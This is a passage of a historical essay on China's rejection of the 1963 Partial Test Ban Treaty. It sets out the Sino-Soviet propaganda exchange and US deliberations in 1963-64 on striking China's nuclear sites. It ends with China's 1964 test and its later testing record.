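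Beijing used the Soviet government's own past statements to attack the treaty's exemption for underground tests. On 29 August 1962 the Soviet negotiator Vasily Kuznetsov had told the Geneva conference that a partial ban would give the West a one-sided military advantage. He argued that it "legalized" underground tests, which the Americans could use to keep improving their weapons. Khrushchev had said something similar on 9 September 1961. Chinese papers reprinted these and other Soviet remarks in full. The *People's Daily* also claimed that Moscow had still held this position in early June 1963. The paper wrote that even after agreeing to the Moscow talks, the Soviet government had formally notified China that the Western proposals could not serve as a basis for agreement.

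Moscow first explained its change of position by saying that science and technology "are developing tempestuously", so what was unacceptable yesterday might be most useful today. The CIA's analysts thought this showed some sensitivity about the change. The explanation reads like an excuse, because the Soviet writers named no discovery that justified the new position.

In September the Soviets gave a better answer. They wrote that underground tests do not improve the types of weapons at the core of Soviet strength, and that the Soviet Union was ahead in those weapons. They presumably meant very large bombs such as the one tested in 1961, which the *Chicago Tribune* put at up to 58 megatons. If so, Moscow did not need to catch up with the Americans' long lead in underground testing, which answers Kuznetsov's objection. The argument offered no reassurance to China, which had no nuclear weapons.

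### The charge of fraud

Beijing feared that the treaty would make people feel safe. On 19 July, before the treaty had a text, the *People's Daily* warned that "some kind-hearted people" would see a partial ban as a step forward. The government said on 31 July that the treaty was a fraud and would do "even greater harm" if nobody exposed it. Chinese propaganda also used the withdrawal clause. According to the London *Observer*, excerpted in Taiwan Review's *Foreign Press Opinion* (1963), it argued that the nuclear powers could resume testing whenever they liked on 90 days' notice, while the socialist countries would stay without weapons for good. This was an exaggeration, because the same clause lets every party leave.

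Moscow replied that the treaty was a limited but real success. It said the treaty had shown the peoples that they could force concessions, and denied that it was "lulling the vigilance of the peoples". It also argued that the treaty would build trust between the blocs and lead to further agreements, above all a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, which Khrushchev described at the signing as the next step. Moscow readily agreed that a ban on all tests would have been better, and complete disarmament better still.

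Zhou thought Washington did not intend to go further. He told the Pakistani ambassador that Kennedy had spoken three times since the agreement and had said each time that it did not affect the manufacture, stockpiling, use or testing of nuclear weapons. This weakens the charge of fraud, because Kennedy was stating the treaty's limits in public. Zhou also claimed that Khrushchev had turned pale at the signing when Rusk declined to promise that the treaty would have great significance. Zhou was not there, and the Chinese news agency had quoted a Reuters report that Khrushchev was "bubbling over with good spirits" at the same ceremony, though the two accounts may describe different moments.

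Some Western conservatives shared the Chinese worry for the opposite reason. The *Chicago Tribune* called the treaty a delusion on 27 July because it expected the Soviet Union to cheat. Moscow used this overlap to accuse China of siding with American "wild men", West German revenge-seekers and French extremists. The Chinese retorted that by signing, Moscow had joined Chiang Kai-shek, the ruler of Taiwan. These accusations were irrelevant to whether the public had misunderstood the treaty, and neither government offered evidence of what people believed.

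### The disarmament counter-proposal

To oppose a popular treaty in the name of peace, the Chinese government had to offer something better. Its statement of 31 July therefore ended with a proposal, and on 2 August Zhou sent the text to the world's heads of government in a letter that Peking Review (1963) printed.

All countries, with or without the bomb, were to declare that they would prohibit and destroy nuclear weapons "completely, thoroughly, totally and resolutely". They would not use, export, import, manufacture, test or stockpile them. They would destroy the existing weapons and the means of delivering them, and close every establishment for nuclear weapons research, testing and production. Four measures were to come first:

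- dismantle all military bases on foreign soil and withdraw all nuclear weapons from abroad;
- create nuclear-free zones in Central Europe, Africa, Latin America and the Asian and Pacific region, the last to include the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan;
- stop exporting and importing nuclear weapons and the technical data for making them;
- end all nuclear tests, including underground tests.

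A conference of the heads of government of all countries would discuss both the final goal and these measures.

The burden of China's proposal would have fallen mainly on other countries. Closing foreign bases would have affected the United States far more than China. The Pacific zone covered both superpowers, so they would have had to remove nuclear weapons from their own territory as an interim step. An end to all tests would also have required China to cancel its own. The proposal had no timetable and no provision for inspection, the issue on which the three powers' talks on a complete test ban had failed.

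American officials called the plan so "sweeping and unrealistic" that it had little chance of being seriously considered, and Moscow dismissed it as propaganda. In September the Soviet writers added that Beijing had copied it from earlier Soviet proposals, which the Chinese had only recently described as illusions. They also said that Beijing had retreated, and that its statement of 1 September asked only for a ban on using nuclear weapons, like the ban on poison gas. They had a motive to exaggerate, but Beijing did move in that direction. On 16 October 1964 Beijing suggested that a world conference begin with a pledge not to use nuclear weapons, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*.

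On 4 August the *Observer* shrewdly argued that the proposal let Mao lead a popular campaign against the bomb while China went on experimenting and kept the option of making nuclear weapons later. Beijing could now portray Moscow, the paper said, as one of a small group that had "made their pile" and wanted to keep everyone else poor.

In the statement on its first nuclear test (translated in Wilson Center 1964), the Chinese government insisted that it would not have needed nuclear weapons if the world had accepted complete prohibition. Nobody can check whether the offer was sincere, because no nuclear power came near accepting it. China risked little by making it, since it could count on a refusal and continued its bomb programme in the meantime. But the same is true of the Soviet Union's 1960 plan for general and complete disarmament, which Moscow held up as proof of its good faith.

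The proposed conference had some support but never met. On 19 August North Vietnam's premier wrote to Zhou to support it (Pham, 1963, *Premier Pham Van Dong Supports Chinese Government Proposal*).

### China's earlier support for a test ban

The Soviet writers thought the Chinese leaders had contradicted themselves. In 1957 Mao had signed a Peace Manifesto, issued by communist parties meeting in Moscow, that called for a ban on making and using nuclear weapons "and, as a first step, an immediate end to the testing". In 1960 a Chinese delegation signed a statement by 81 parties that listed a ban on testing and making such weapons among the tangible results to fight for on the way to general disarmament.

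Beijing could fairly answer that both documents referred to all tests, while the treaty stopped only some of them. The words "as a first step" are harder to explain. Beijing blamed Khrushchev for having separated a test ban from disarmament in February 1956, yet Mao signed a manifesto containing the same separation more than a year later.

China's attitude to testing had also shifted with its allies' interests. When Moscow broke the moratorium by resuming atmospheric tests in September 1961, Chen Yi praised the decision as a step to defend world peace, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Talks on Bomb*. The Soviet position was no more consistent, as Kuznetsov's 1962 speech shows.

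The objection therefore refutes Beijing's claim to have been consistent. It weakens the four charges much less, because they are about the treaty and their truth does not depend on what Mao signed in 1957.

### Fallout

The objection that the treaty did some good was harder for Beijing to answer. The Soviet writers said atmospheric tests had released strontium-90 and caesium-137 from explosions with a total yield of hundreds of millions of tons of TNT. They cited scientists' estimates that every new series of tests endangered the health and lives of hundreds of thousands of people. They argued that without the treaty, atmospheric tests would have resumed that year or soon after and spread to new parts of the world.

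The government that supplied the figures had set off about half of these explosions, but the harm was real, and the treaty dealt with its main source. By Fedchenko's count, the treaty's three original parties had carried out all but four of the atmospheric and underwater explosions through 1962.

Moscow complained that Beijing ignored the arguments about fallout. Zhou's letter to the heads of government does not mention fallout, and he and Chen Yi did not raise it in their talk with the Pakistani ambassador. They could have replied that the three powers had caused nearly all the contamination and were giving up atmospheric tests after learning what they needed from them. They could also have pointed out that a complete ban would have ended the fallout too, and that a first Chinese bomb of about 20,000 tons, the size of the first American one, would add roughly a ten-thousandth to a total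 of 200 million tons.

The last of these points would soon have failed, because a state that intends to build an arsenal does not stop at one test. New fallout also harms the people beneath it, whoever caused most of the earlier fallout. Beijing had no good answer on fallout, so it was wrong to call the treaty simply a fraud. The treaty was well suited both to reduce a danger to health and to preserve a military advantage.

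### The contest for signatures

The Soviet government said that more than 90 states had signed by 21 September. It called this a worldwide referendum that had dealt the Chinese leaders a "serious moral and political defeat". The signatories included most of the newly independent states of Asia and Africa, the countries that China claimed to be defending. Their governments may have cared more about fallout than about a bomb that few of them could hope to build. Some states probably did sign because they feared isolation, but the Soviet writers said this only about governments they disliked, such as those of West Germany and Spain.

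Albania, North Korea and North Vietnam sided with China, arguing that a partial ban gave the West a military advantage. Albania had been China's ally against Khrushchev for some years. North Korea was the most outspoken of the three. Its leading newspapers published the Chinese statement and apparently ignored the Soviet reply, and on 4 August the party daily wrote that the treaty created favourable conditions for American "nuclear supremacy". That month, an international communist journal edited in Prague dropped its Korean edition. The CIA's *Bi-Weekly Propaganda Guidance* (1963) read this as a sign that North Korea had joined China in withdrawing from the journal.

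North Vietnam depended on both communist powers and was more careful. On 7 August, Hanoi's newspapers ran excerpts of about equal length from the Chinese and Soviet statements, cutting China's worst insults to Moscow. The day before, the party newspaper had attacked partial bans but barely alluded to the treaty. It did not mention the Chinese plan for a world conference, which North Vietnam's premier endorsed two weeks later.

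France also refused to sign, because President Charles de Gaulle was building a nuclear force and would not give up testing while the larger powers kept their nuclear weapons. Moscow declared that his plans had "nothing to do with the interests of peace". Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post* wrote that China now occupied the same position in the communist camp as de Gaulle did in the Western one. The comparison is apt on nuclear weapons, since both refused to rely on an ally's. But Beijing, unlike de Gaulle, was trying to recruit other governments against the treaty.

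Beijing struggled to recruit support even among sympathetic organisations. At Hiroshima, Zhu called the treaty a "crime" and urged the conference to repudiate it. The conference was already breaking up because the Japanese socialists had walked out in protest at communist manipulation, and its final report did not mention the treaty. The Japanese Communist Party, which usually sided with Beijing, had asked the conference to take no position. According to the Soviet account of an Afro-Asian Solidarity Organisation meeting in Nicosia, the Chinese delegates failed to stop a resolution approving the treaty, did not dare to vote against it, and made a separate statement before they left.

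The rival Chinese government in Taiwan signed the copy of the treaty held in Washington, and Beijing used this to accuse Moscow of accepting "two Chinas". Moscow replied that it had warned the Americans during the talks that it would not recognise such a signature. It said that only Beijing could sign for China, and that Beijing's refusal to do so had given Taiwan an opening.

### The talk with Pakistan's ambassador

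Beijing's private diplomacy was much gentler than its broadcasts. On 12 August Zhou and Chen received Pakistan's ambassador, Raza. Pakistan belonged to two Western alliances, but it shared China's hostility to India and had been moving closer to Beijing. According to the Wilson Center record, Chen said that China could not sign because "this treaty is targeted against us", but that whether Pakistan signed was its own affair. He hoped it would stay out or, if that was difficult, sign conditionally, "so as not to raise suspicions".

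Raza had just received two cables from his foreign minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. He said that staying out would cause "legal and technical difficulties", but that Pakistan would try to find a way to sign with conditions. Its ambassadors already had instructions to release a statement when they signed, calling for quick moves to ban underground tests and proliferation and, in time, for the destruction of all nuclear weapons. Without these steps, the treaty would become "empty and worthless". By the time Beijing asked it for restraint, Pakistan had also agreed to sign in Moscow on behalf of the Philippines, which had no diplomatic relations with the Soviet Union.

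Chen called the Pakistani position "rather good" and did not press. He accepted that the two countries could not hold exactly the same view, but said they should together expose two dangers, an American and Soviet monopoly that was both nuclear and political, and the possibility that the United States might give nuclear weapons to India. The treaty did not make such a transfer easier, since it has no clause on transfers and barred India, which signed it, from testing in the atmosphere. But Raza's concern was India, and he said that his country's leaders spent "all day and night" on the subject.

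Chen also endorsed a ban on proliferation, less than a year after his government had told Moscow that it would not tolerate an agreement denying China the bomb. The two positions can be reconciled if the ban comes with the destruction of all existing weapons, as China proposed, or if it comes after China gets the bomb.

Pakistan signed that month. Although Beijing was publicly calling it a sacred duty to expose the treaty as a fraud, in private it settled for a political statement that Pakistan made on signing. This won Beijing some criticism of the treaty but no exemption from it, because such a statement does not change what a treaty requires.

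## What Washington and Moscow intended towards China

Chen Yi told Pakistan's ambassador in August 1963 that the treaty was aimed at China. American papers released since show that he was largely right about Washington. On 22 January 1963, six months before the Moscow talks, President Kennedy told the National Security Council that the "primary purpose" of negotiating with the Soviets was to "halt or delay" a Chinese atomic capability. He thought a treaty without China would "not be very meaningful". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) takes these remarks from *Foreign Relations*, the State Department's official edition of American diplomatic papers.

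Kennedy was speaking privately to his own officials, so he was not making propaganda. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the armed services, opposed a test ban, and he may have exaggerated China's importance to persuade anyone who shared their doubts.

### Kennedy and the Chinese bomb, January to June 1963

Kennedy was nonetheless alarmed. On 10 January his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA, John McCone, that the president thought a Chinese bomb would upset world politics so badly that it would be "intolerable". Kennedy wanted to be ready to take "some form of action" unless China agreed to stop developing one.

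China was free to refuse a test ban, so Kennedy was counting on Moscow to help use one to delay China's bomb. He believed the Soviets were as keen as he was to use an agreement to put pressure on Beijing. On 23 January, Averell Harriman, whom Kennedy would send to Moscow that summer, wrote to him proposing an understanding with the Soviets on Germany and China, built on a test ban and a non-proliferation agreement. After that, Harriman wrote, "together we could compel China to stop nuclear development", if necessary by threatening to destroy the plants.

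American leaders also feared that a Chinese explosion would wreck a test ban. Rusk told Japan's foreign minister in December 1962 that a Chinese test would "destroy" the treaty. In late June 1963 Kennedy told the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, that the United States would have to resume testing once China had tested. Kennedy therefore had a reason to want China in the treaty even if he had cared only about fallout or relations with Moscow.

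In February a senior Pentagon official, Paul Nitze, asked the Joint Chiefs how the United States might induce China to sign. Their reply of 29 April listed propaganda, sabotage, a naval blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, air attacks on the nuclear plants and a tactical nuclear strike on a Chinese target. They did not recommend these measures. General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, called overt force "unrealistic", because China might not keep its word if it signed under duress. He thought Soviet cooperation might make China give in quickly rather than fight back, but the chiefs doubted that Moscow would cooperate.

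At lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on 17 May, Bundy nevertheless proposed a "private and serious exchange of views" on the Chinese programme. Dobrynin complained about NATO's planned joint nuclear force and refused to discuss China.

In June another Pentagon official, Arthur Barber, drafted a series of steps that began with the Soviets trying to persuade China and ended with joint American and Soviet air strikes. He thought Moscow would never agree unless Washington dropped or changed the NATO force. Kennedy suggested giving it up as part of a non-proliferation agreement, but Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

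The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces a diary entry of 21 June by Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The entry describes a White House meeting on the test ban and mentions an "accidental drop" on China's nuclear facilities, a passage missing from the *Foreign Relations* version. William Foster, who ran the American disarmament agency, recalled in 1964 that Kennedy would "think out loud" about sending an "anonymous airplane" to attack the facilities. Such musings are poor evidence of a plan, but they strongly suggest that Kennedy connected the test ban with the Chinese bomb.

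### Harriman's questions and Khrushchev's answers

Harriman and the British negotiator, Lord Hailsham, met Khrushchev in the Kremlin on the afternoon of 15 July. Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16* that they talked for more than three hours and that he raised China twice.

The first time, Harriman asked Khrushchev about the situation with China. Khrushchev looked around the table, asked where China was, and suggested that Harriman go to Peking, if he could get a visa. Near the end, Harriman said that before he went home he wanted to discuss what would happen when China exploded its bomb. Khrushchev saw no use in discussing what might happen somewhere. He said the balance of forces would not change, because exploding a bomb was different from producing weapons, and so far only the United States and the Soviet Union had been able to accumulate them.

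Harriman persisted. He had read in the Soviet newspapers that the party was worried about Chinese views on nuclear war, and he said Moscow could hardly object if Washington worried even more. Khrushchev admitted the disagreement but said the Chinese would surely come to see the Soviet position as more realistic. He then joked that Harriman was trying to get him expelled from the party.

In the same meeting Harriman said the Americans believed that no country could acquire a nuclear capability without atmospheric testing. India, Pakistan and North Korea later proved him wrong, but the remark is good evidence that the American side expected the treaty to prevent any signatory without the bomb from acquiring one.

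In an instruction dated the same day, Kennedy told Harriman to find out what Khrushchev thought about "limiting or preventing Chinese nuclear development" and whether he would "take Soviet action" or "accept U.S. action" to that end. The instruction looks like a reply to Khrushchev's point about stockpiles, since Kennedy wanted Harriman to stress that even small Chinese forces "could be very dangerous to us all". Two days later Harriman told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that he wanted to see Khrushchev privately. On 18 July he cabled that he had raised China whenever he could, "so far without anything to show for it".

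Harriman got a fuller answer from Khrushchev on 26 July. Khrushchev played down the quarrel with Beijing and rejected Harriman's argument that a nuclear China could threaten Moscow. He expected the bomb to make China "more restrained", because those without nuclear weapons "shouted the loudest". Burr and Richelson's account gives no sign that Harriman proposed a specific plan for an attack to him.

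The negotiators had initialled the treaty the day before, so the United States had agreed to it without any Soviet commitment on China, even though Kennedy had said in January that a treaty without China would mean little. If he had considered stopping the Chinese bomb essential, he would have had reason to hold out for more.

### What Moscow wanted from the treaty

Harriman thought that Khrushchev also meant to use the treaty against China, though in a different way. In his *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* of 18 July, he suggested that Khrushchev's first concern was the contest with Beijing for leadership of the communist movement. In Harriman's view, Khrushchev could not get China to sign, so he would get as many other countries as possible to sign and isolate China on an emotional subject.

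Harriman based this partly on a conversation with Yuri Zhukov, the foreign editor of *Pravda*. In 1962 Zhukov had told him that world opinion would force China to join if Washington and Moscow agreed. Now he said that "all 130 countries" should sign, after which the poorer ones, especially in Africa, would put extremely strong pressure on China.

Harriman called his theory too "nebulous" to guide his negotiating. It is also an American's guess at Soviet motives, and Zhukov may have been telling him what he wanted to hear. But Moscow's later behaviour fits the theory well. Within two months the Soviet government was boasting about the number of signatures and calling them a defeat for the Chinese leaders. On 10 October Gromyko told Kennedy that a non-proliferation agreement would make China's political situation "more difficult and delicate".

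Khrushchev had good reasons not to join the Americans in stopping China's nuclear programme. Burr and Richelson argue that he could not agree to isolate China while France, an American ally, was also staying out of the treaty. Any leak of talks with Washington about action against another communist state would have damaged him at home and abroad. He had already stopped helping the Chinese programme, so his calm about it in front of Harriman may have been partly an act, but it still shows that he would not help the Americans stop it.

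Khrushchev also wanted things from the West that had little to do with China. On 15 July he asked for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, a freeze on military budgets at 1963 levels, and control posts to prevent a surprise attack. He said he was about to cut spending on missiles and put 5.8 billion roubles into chemical fertiliser.

The non-aggression pact caused trouble. In *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, dated 17 July, Harriman described a session in which he asked for a clause protecting Western access to West Berlin. Gromyko was "greatly disappointed", and Harriman feared that Moscow would hold up the test ban to get the pact. The telegram does not mention China.

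### Plans for an attack on China's nuclear sites

After Khrushchev's refusal, American officials began to plan without him. On 31 July, the day Beijing called the treaty a fraud, William Bundy, an assistant secretary of defence and McGeorge Bundy's brother, secretly asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack China's nuclear programme with conventional weapons. The attack was to cause the "severest impact and delay". Burr and Richelson presume that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had approved the request. The next day Kennedy told a press conference that China's nuclear ambitions might create a "menacing situation" and that he wanted to take steps to make it less likely.

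In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler and the head of its security services, came to Washington and proposed commando raids on China's nuclear sites, with American transport and technical help. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could be flown to a site as remote as Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, without losing the planes. Chiang replied that CIA officials had called the operation feasible the day before. Kennedy, who had approved the disastrous landing of Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, asked for better intelligence first. McCone and Chiang nevertheless set up a joint group to study the raids.

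On 18 November, four days before Kennedy's assassination, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Maxwell Taylor, circulated a paper headed "Unconventional Warfare Program BRAVO" on how to prevent or delay the Chinese bomb. In mid-December the chiefs finished the plan that William Bundy had requested. It required so many bombing sorties that they proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same targets. Burr and Richelson have no doubt that the chiefs' superiors ignored the proposal.

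The planners also misunderstood what they would be attacking. The U.S. State Department's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 13–2–63, July 24* (1963) states that the gaps in American information "remain substantial". American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium and took the plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor, partly because it resembled a French one. The plant actually processed uranium.

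US intelligence analysts thought the building at Lanzhou, where China was about to produce the uranium for its bomb, could hold about 1,800 separation stages, fewer than half of the 4,000 they considered necessary. A successful raid on Baotou would have left the Lanzhou enrichment plant standing.

### Robert Johnson's case against an attack

The main opposition came from Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist on the State Department's Policy Planning Council. By June 1963 he had drafted a study of more than 200 pages, and he circulated a shorter version in October. He argued that a Chinese bomb would not "alter the real relations of power among the major states" or the military balance in Asia.

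Johnson reasoned that Chinese leaders would be cautious because American forces could reach China while Chinese forces could not reach the United States. The leaders would know that major aggression might bring an attack on their small arsenal, so they would probably not use it first unless the mainland was under serious attack. He thought they wanted the bomb mainly to deter such an attack. He expected the main problem to be political, since nervous neighbours might loosen their ties with Washington. To prevent this, he recommended promising help to friendly governments and backing those promises with conventional forces strong enough that the United States would not have to rely on nuclear weapons.

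Rusk liked the study. Robert Komer, a White House official, told McGeorge Bundy in November that there would be "less incentive" to attack China if it was going to stay cautious. But no civilian had yet examined an attack in detail, and Johnson received that assignment too.

In his second study, finished in April 1964, he considered four methods:

- American bombers would need too many sorties to destroy the sites completely.
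- Taiwan could not carry out an air raid alone, and Washington could not convincingly hide its help.
- Agents already inside China could not do it, because the Americans had none suitable.
- A team of 100 saboteurs from Taiwan could do great damage if dropped by air, but could not finish the job.

Johnson accepted that a successful attack would remove India's immediate reason for building a bomb, and perhaps Japan's. But he thought it would gain only four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground with better air defences. China might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. And the Americans might have failed to identify some sites; they had in fact misjudged the most important one.

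He also considered whether arms control agreements could justify an attack. He thought world opinion might accept one if China was openly flouting worldwide treaties on non-proliferation and the production of nuclear material, but he saw that such treaties would probably come too late, after China had already tested. His argument is still the clearest link between American arms control and American plans for force. Foster had similarly recalled that Kennedy would consider "politically dangerous moves" to make China comply with the test ban.

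McGeorge Bundy was not persuaded. In April 1964 he and a colleague complained that a summary of Johnson's views "defused the issue too much". *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*, in the *Los Angeles Times*, quotes his note on a memo about a possible strike: "I'm for this". Burr and Richelson think he may only have been asking for more analysis, though the note reads like an endorsement of bombing.

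Johnson's forecast held up better than the alarmed predictions. In *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, Burr (2014) judges that the early studies by the RAND Corporation and the State Department's intelligence bureau were also more accurate than the Pentagon's "overwrought" scenario.

### The decision of September 1964

By September 1964 an early Chinese nuclear test looked likely. On 15 September Rusk, McNamara, McCone and McGeorge Bundy met at the State Department. They preferred to let China test rather than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", but they left open the option of attacking China's nuclear sites if the United States and China were already fighting. They also wanted to ask Moscow again about a joint warning or even joint preventive action. The new president, Lyndon Johnson, agreed the same day.

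Bundy met Dobrynin on 25 September. The ambassador spoke frankly about the split with China and blamed Mao's "personal megalomania", but he took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance against either superpower. Khrushchev had told Harriman almost exactly the same thing fourteen months earlier.

It is hard to say how much Robert Johnson's papers influenced the outcome. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) credits them in its title but says only that they "may have contributed" in its text. Rusk sent the president a short summary of them in the spring. But the president was also running for re-election as the candidate of peace and trying to keep the war in Vietnam from spreading to China. Moscow's refusal mattered as well, since the Joint Chiefs had said in 1963 that an attack without Soviet consent was unrealistic.

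### Other reasons for the treaty

Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union began discussing a test ban in the 1950s, when a Chinese bomb was a distant prospect, so concern about China cannot be why they first wanted a ban.

The treaty's most controversial feature, the exemption for underground tests, did not come from policy towards China either. The Americans and the British had proposed a ban on tests everywhere but underground on 27 August 1962. In Moscow, Harriman and Hailsham still said they would prefer to ban all tests. Khrushchev refused to allow even one inspection, so they settled for the partial ban, which needed none. A complete ban would have been worse for China, because a signatory could not lawfully have tested a bomb at all.

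Harriman told Khrushchev that a partial ban would relieve people's fears that atmospheric tests endangered future generations. Khrushchev agreed that ending contamination would be a "big thing indeed" but added that it would not stop the arms race. In a television address on 26 July, Kennedy gave four reasons for the treaty: easing tension, ending fallout, slowing the spread of nuclear weapons and limiting the arms race. The third reason applied to every country without the bomb, not only China.

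The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had given Kennedy and Khrushchev a strong reason to reduce tension. In June 1963, a few weeks before the Moscow talks, they agreed to set up a direct communications link between their capitals. In a conciliatory speech on 10 June, Kennedy argued that a test ban would help the nuclear powers deal with the further spread of nuclear weapons. Khrushchev told Harriman it was the best speech by any president since Roosevelt, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*.

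Concern about Germany is the motive hardest to separate from concern about China. Moscow feared a West German bomb, and Harriman also found the prospect alarming. In his January letter, he treated the two countries as parts of one bargain, in which Washington would help keep the bomb from West Germany and Moscow would help keep it from China. This never became a formal deal, because Washington kept its plan for a NATO force and Moscow would not act against China. But a West German signature on the test ban would still reassure Moscow, whatever China did.

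### The historians' dispute

McGeorge Bundy wrote in 1988 that the discussions of preventive action had been "talk, not serious planning or real intent". That same year, "JFK, China, and the Bomb", by the historian Gordon Chang, became the first publication to document that Kennedy and his advisers had considered using force. Burr and Richelson, working from papers released later, support Chang. They also found that Bundy himself had been the main figure in the effort. He had approached Dobrynin about China twice, and the Joint Chiefs had produced an attack plan, so his account is hard to accept.

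The instruction of 15 July 1963 is harder to interpret. Chang, like Burr and Richelson, thinks Kennedy wanted Harriman to explore joint political and, if necessary, military action. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of nuclear strategy, argues that Kennedy had nothing specific in mind and was not really pressing for a strike. The word "action" allows both readings. Harriman's mild questions in the Kremlin fit Freedman's reading, but the request for an attack plan sixteen days after the instruction fits Chang's better.

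Historians also differ on how far China explains the treaty. Chang puts it near the centre of Kennedy's thinking, while others, including Marc Trachtenberg, give more weight to a settlement with Moscow over Germany. Kennedy's words in January support Chang's view, but his decision in July to accept a treaty with no Chinese signature and no Soviet promise suggests that China was not his main reason. Most likely, China was one of Kennedy's strongest reasons for seeking a test ban, and he had enough other reasons to accept one that did little about China.

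### How Beijing's charges stand up

Beijing's charge that the treaty was meant to tie China's hands is well supported in Washington's case. Kennedy said as much in private, and his officials looked for ways to make China comply. The evidence about Moscow supports a weaker claim. Khrushchev probably wanted to isolate China and may have hoped that other countries would shame it into signing, but he and his ambassador turned down every American approach about going further. The *People's Daily* was therefore wrong to call the treaty "a U.S.-Soviet alliance against China pure and simple", although Washington wanted something close to one.

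The charge about the nuclear monopoly is also partly right, since both governments wanted to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. But the United States opposed it even in countries that were not its enemies. In September 1961 George McGhee, the State Department's planning chief, suggested encouraging and perhaps helping India to test a bomb first, so that it would "beat Communist China to the punch". Rusk, the Secretary of State, vetoed even a cautious version because it would start the United States down "a jungle path from which I see no exit". Chen Yi therefore had some reason to worry about American nuclear help for India, even though Rusk had rejected the idea.

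Beijing was right that the treaty created a double standard in practice, but wrong if it meant that the negotiators had designed the underground exemption to exclude China.

Kennedy spoke openly in public about the treaty's limits, which weakens the charge of fraud. But he concealed that his negotiator, while presenting the ban as a first step towards peace, was also asking Khrushchev to accept American action against China's nuclear programme. Beijing suspected such collusion but had no proof, and the American papers that would have supported half of its suspicion stayed secret for decades.

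## The 1964 test and China's later conduct outside the treaty

China exploded its first atomic bomb at three in the afternoon on 16 October 1964, on top of a 102-metre tower at Lop Nur. The 1,550-kilogram device used explosives to compress a core of about 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from the Lanzhou plant. The yield was about 22 kilotons, close to that of the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki. Because the test was atmospheric, it would have violated the Partial Test Ban Treaty if China had been a party.

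### The choice of date

Zhou Enlai supervised the preparations for the test as chairman of a special party commission. ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an excerpt from M. Taylor Fravel's history of Chinese military strategy, describes how the leaders chose the date. Zhang Aiping, the general in charge of the test, rehearsed it in August with all the components. On 16 and 17 September, the commission debated whether to test in October or wait until spring 1965.

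The main reason to delay the test was fear of an American attack. A test would show Washington how far China had come while China still had no bomb it could use in reply. The commission did not know that President Johnson and his advisers had decided on 15 September, the day before it met, not to make an unprovoked attack.

On 21 September Zhou offered Mao several dates for the test (*Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong on the Nuclear Explosion*, 1964). Mao chose the early option, saying "since it will scare people, let's do it earlier". The leaders then postponed the test from early to mid-October because foreign dignitaries would be in China for the national day.

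Zhou told the leadership on 11 October that the crew would choose a day for the test between the 15th and the 20th, depending on the weather. His note, *Letter from Zhou Enlai to Mao Zedong, et al* (1964), suggests that he still took the threat of an attack seriously. He asked the chief of the general staff to check the air defences, and he made Liu Jie, the minister for the nuclear industry, responsible for moving documents, equipment and instruments. The instruction to Liu is clear in the Chinese text but garbled in the English translation. Only eight people were to know the timing. On the telephone, the bomb was called "Miss Qiu", the tower her "dressing table" and the detonator her "braid".

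### Whether the treaty changed the programme

The treaty does not seem to have sped up or slowed down the first test. In October 1962 the bomb designers planned for a test in the winter of 1964, and they finished slightly early. Leaders angered by the treaty could not have sped up the work much in the summer of 1963, because Lanzhou produced no highly enriched uranium until January 1964. Reed (2008), in *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996*, credits China's unusual speed to intellectual rigour, technical skill, hard work and intelligence gathering.

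The treaty may have redirected some of the research. Some Chinese accounts say that Zhou ordered preparations for underground tests after the three powers signed. This is plausible, since Beijing could expect growing pressure against atmospheric tests, but the evidence is weak. Most of it comes from memoirs and authorised histories published decades later, when former participants had good reason to praise Zhou's foresight. John Lewis and Xue Litai's *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), the pioneering Western history of the programme, draws on much the same kind of material. Hui Zhang's *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing* uses newer Chinese sources, but a dated copy of the order would be far better evidence than any recollection.

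If Zhou did give such an order, it had little effect for years. China held its first eight tests in the open air and its first underground test in September 1969, six years after the treaty. It did not hold another underground test until 1975. According to Fravel, Zhou passed on a schedule after the 1964 test, which called for an air-dropped bomb in 1965, a missile with a nuclear warhead in 1966 and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. The engineers met all three dates.

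| Date | Explosion | Approximate yield | Lawful for a party to the treaty? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October 1964 | First bomb, on a tower | 22 kilotons | No |
| 14 May 1965 | First bomb dropped from an aircraft | 35 kilotons | No |
| 27 October 1966 | Warhead on a missile flown nearly 900 kilometres | 12 kilotons | No |
| 17 June 1967 | First full-scale hydrogen bomb | 3.3 megatons | No |
| 23 September 1969 | First underground test, in a tunnel | 19 kilotons | Only if no debris left China |
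| 17 November 1976 | Largest Chinese test | 4 megatons | No |
| 16 October 1980 | Last atmospheric test | 1 megaton | No |
| 29 July 1996 | Last acknowledged test, in a tunnel | 3 kilotons | Yes, if no debris left China |

China went from its first atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb in 32 months, using only tests that the treaty banned. If it had signed, it would have had to test underground, which it had no experience of doing, so refusing the treaty probably saved it several years.

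### The government statement

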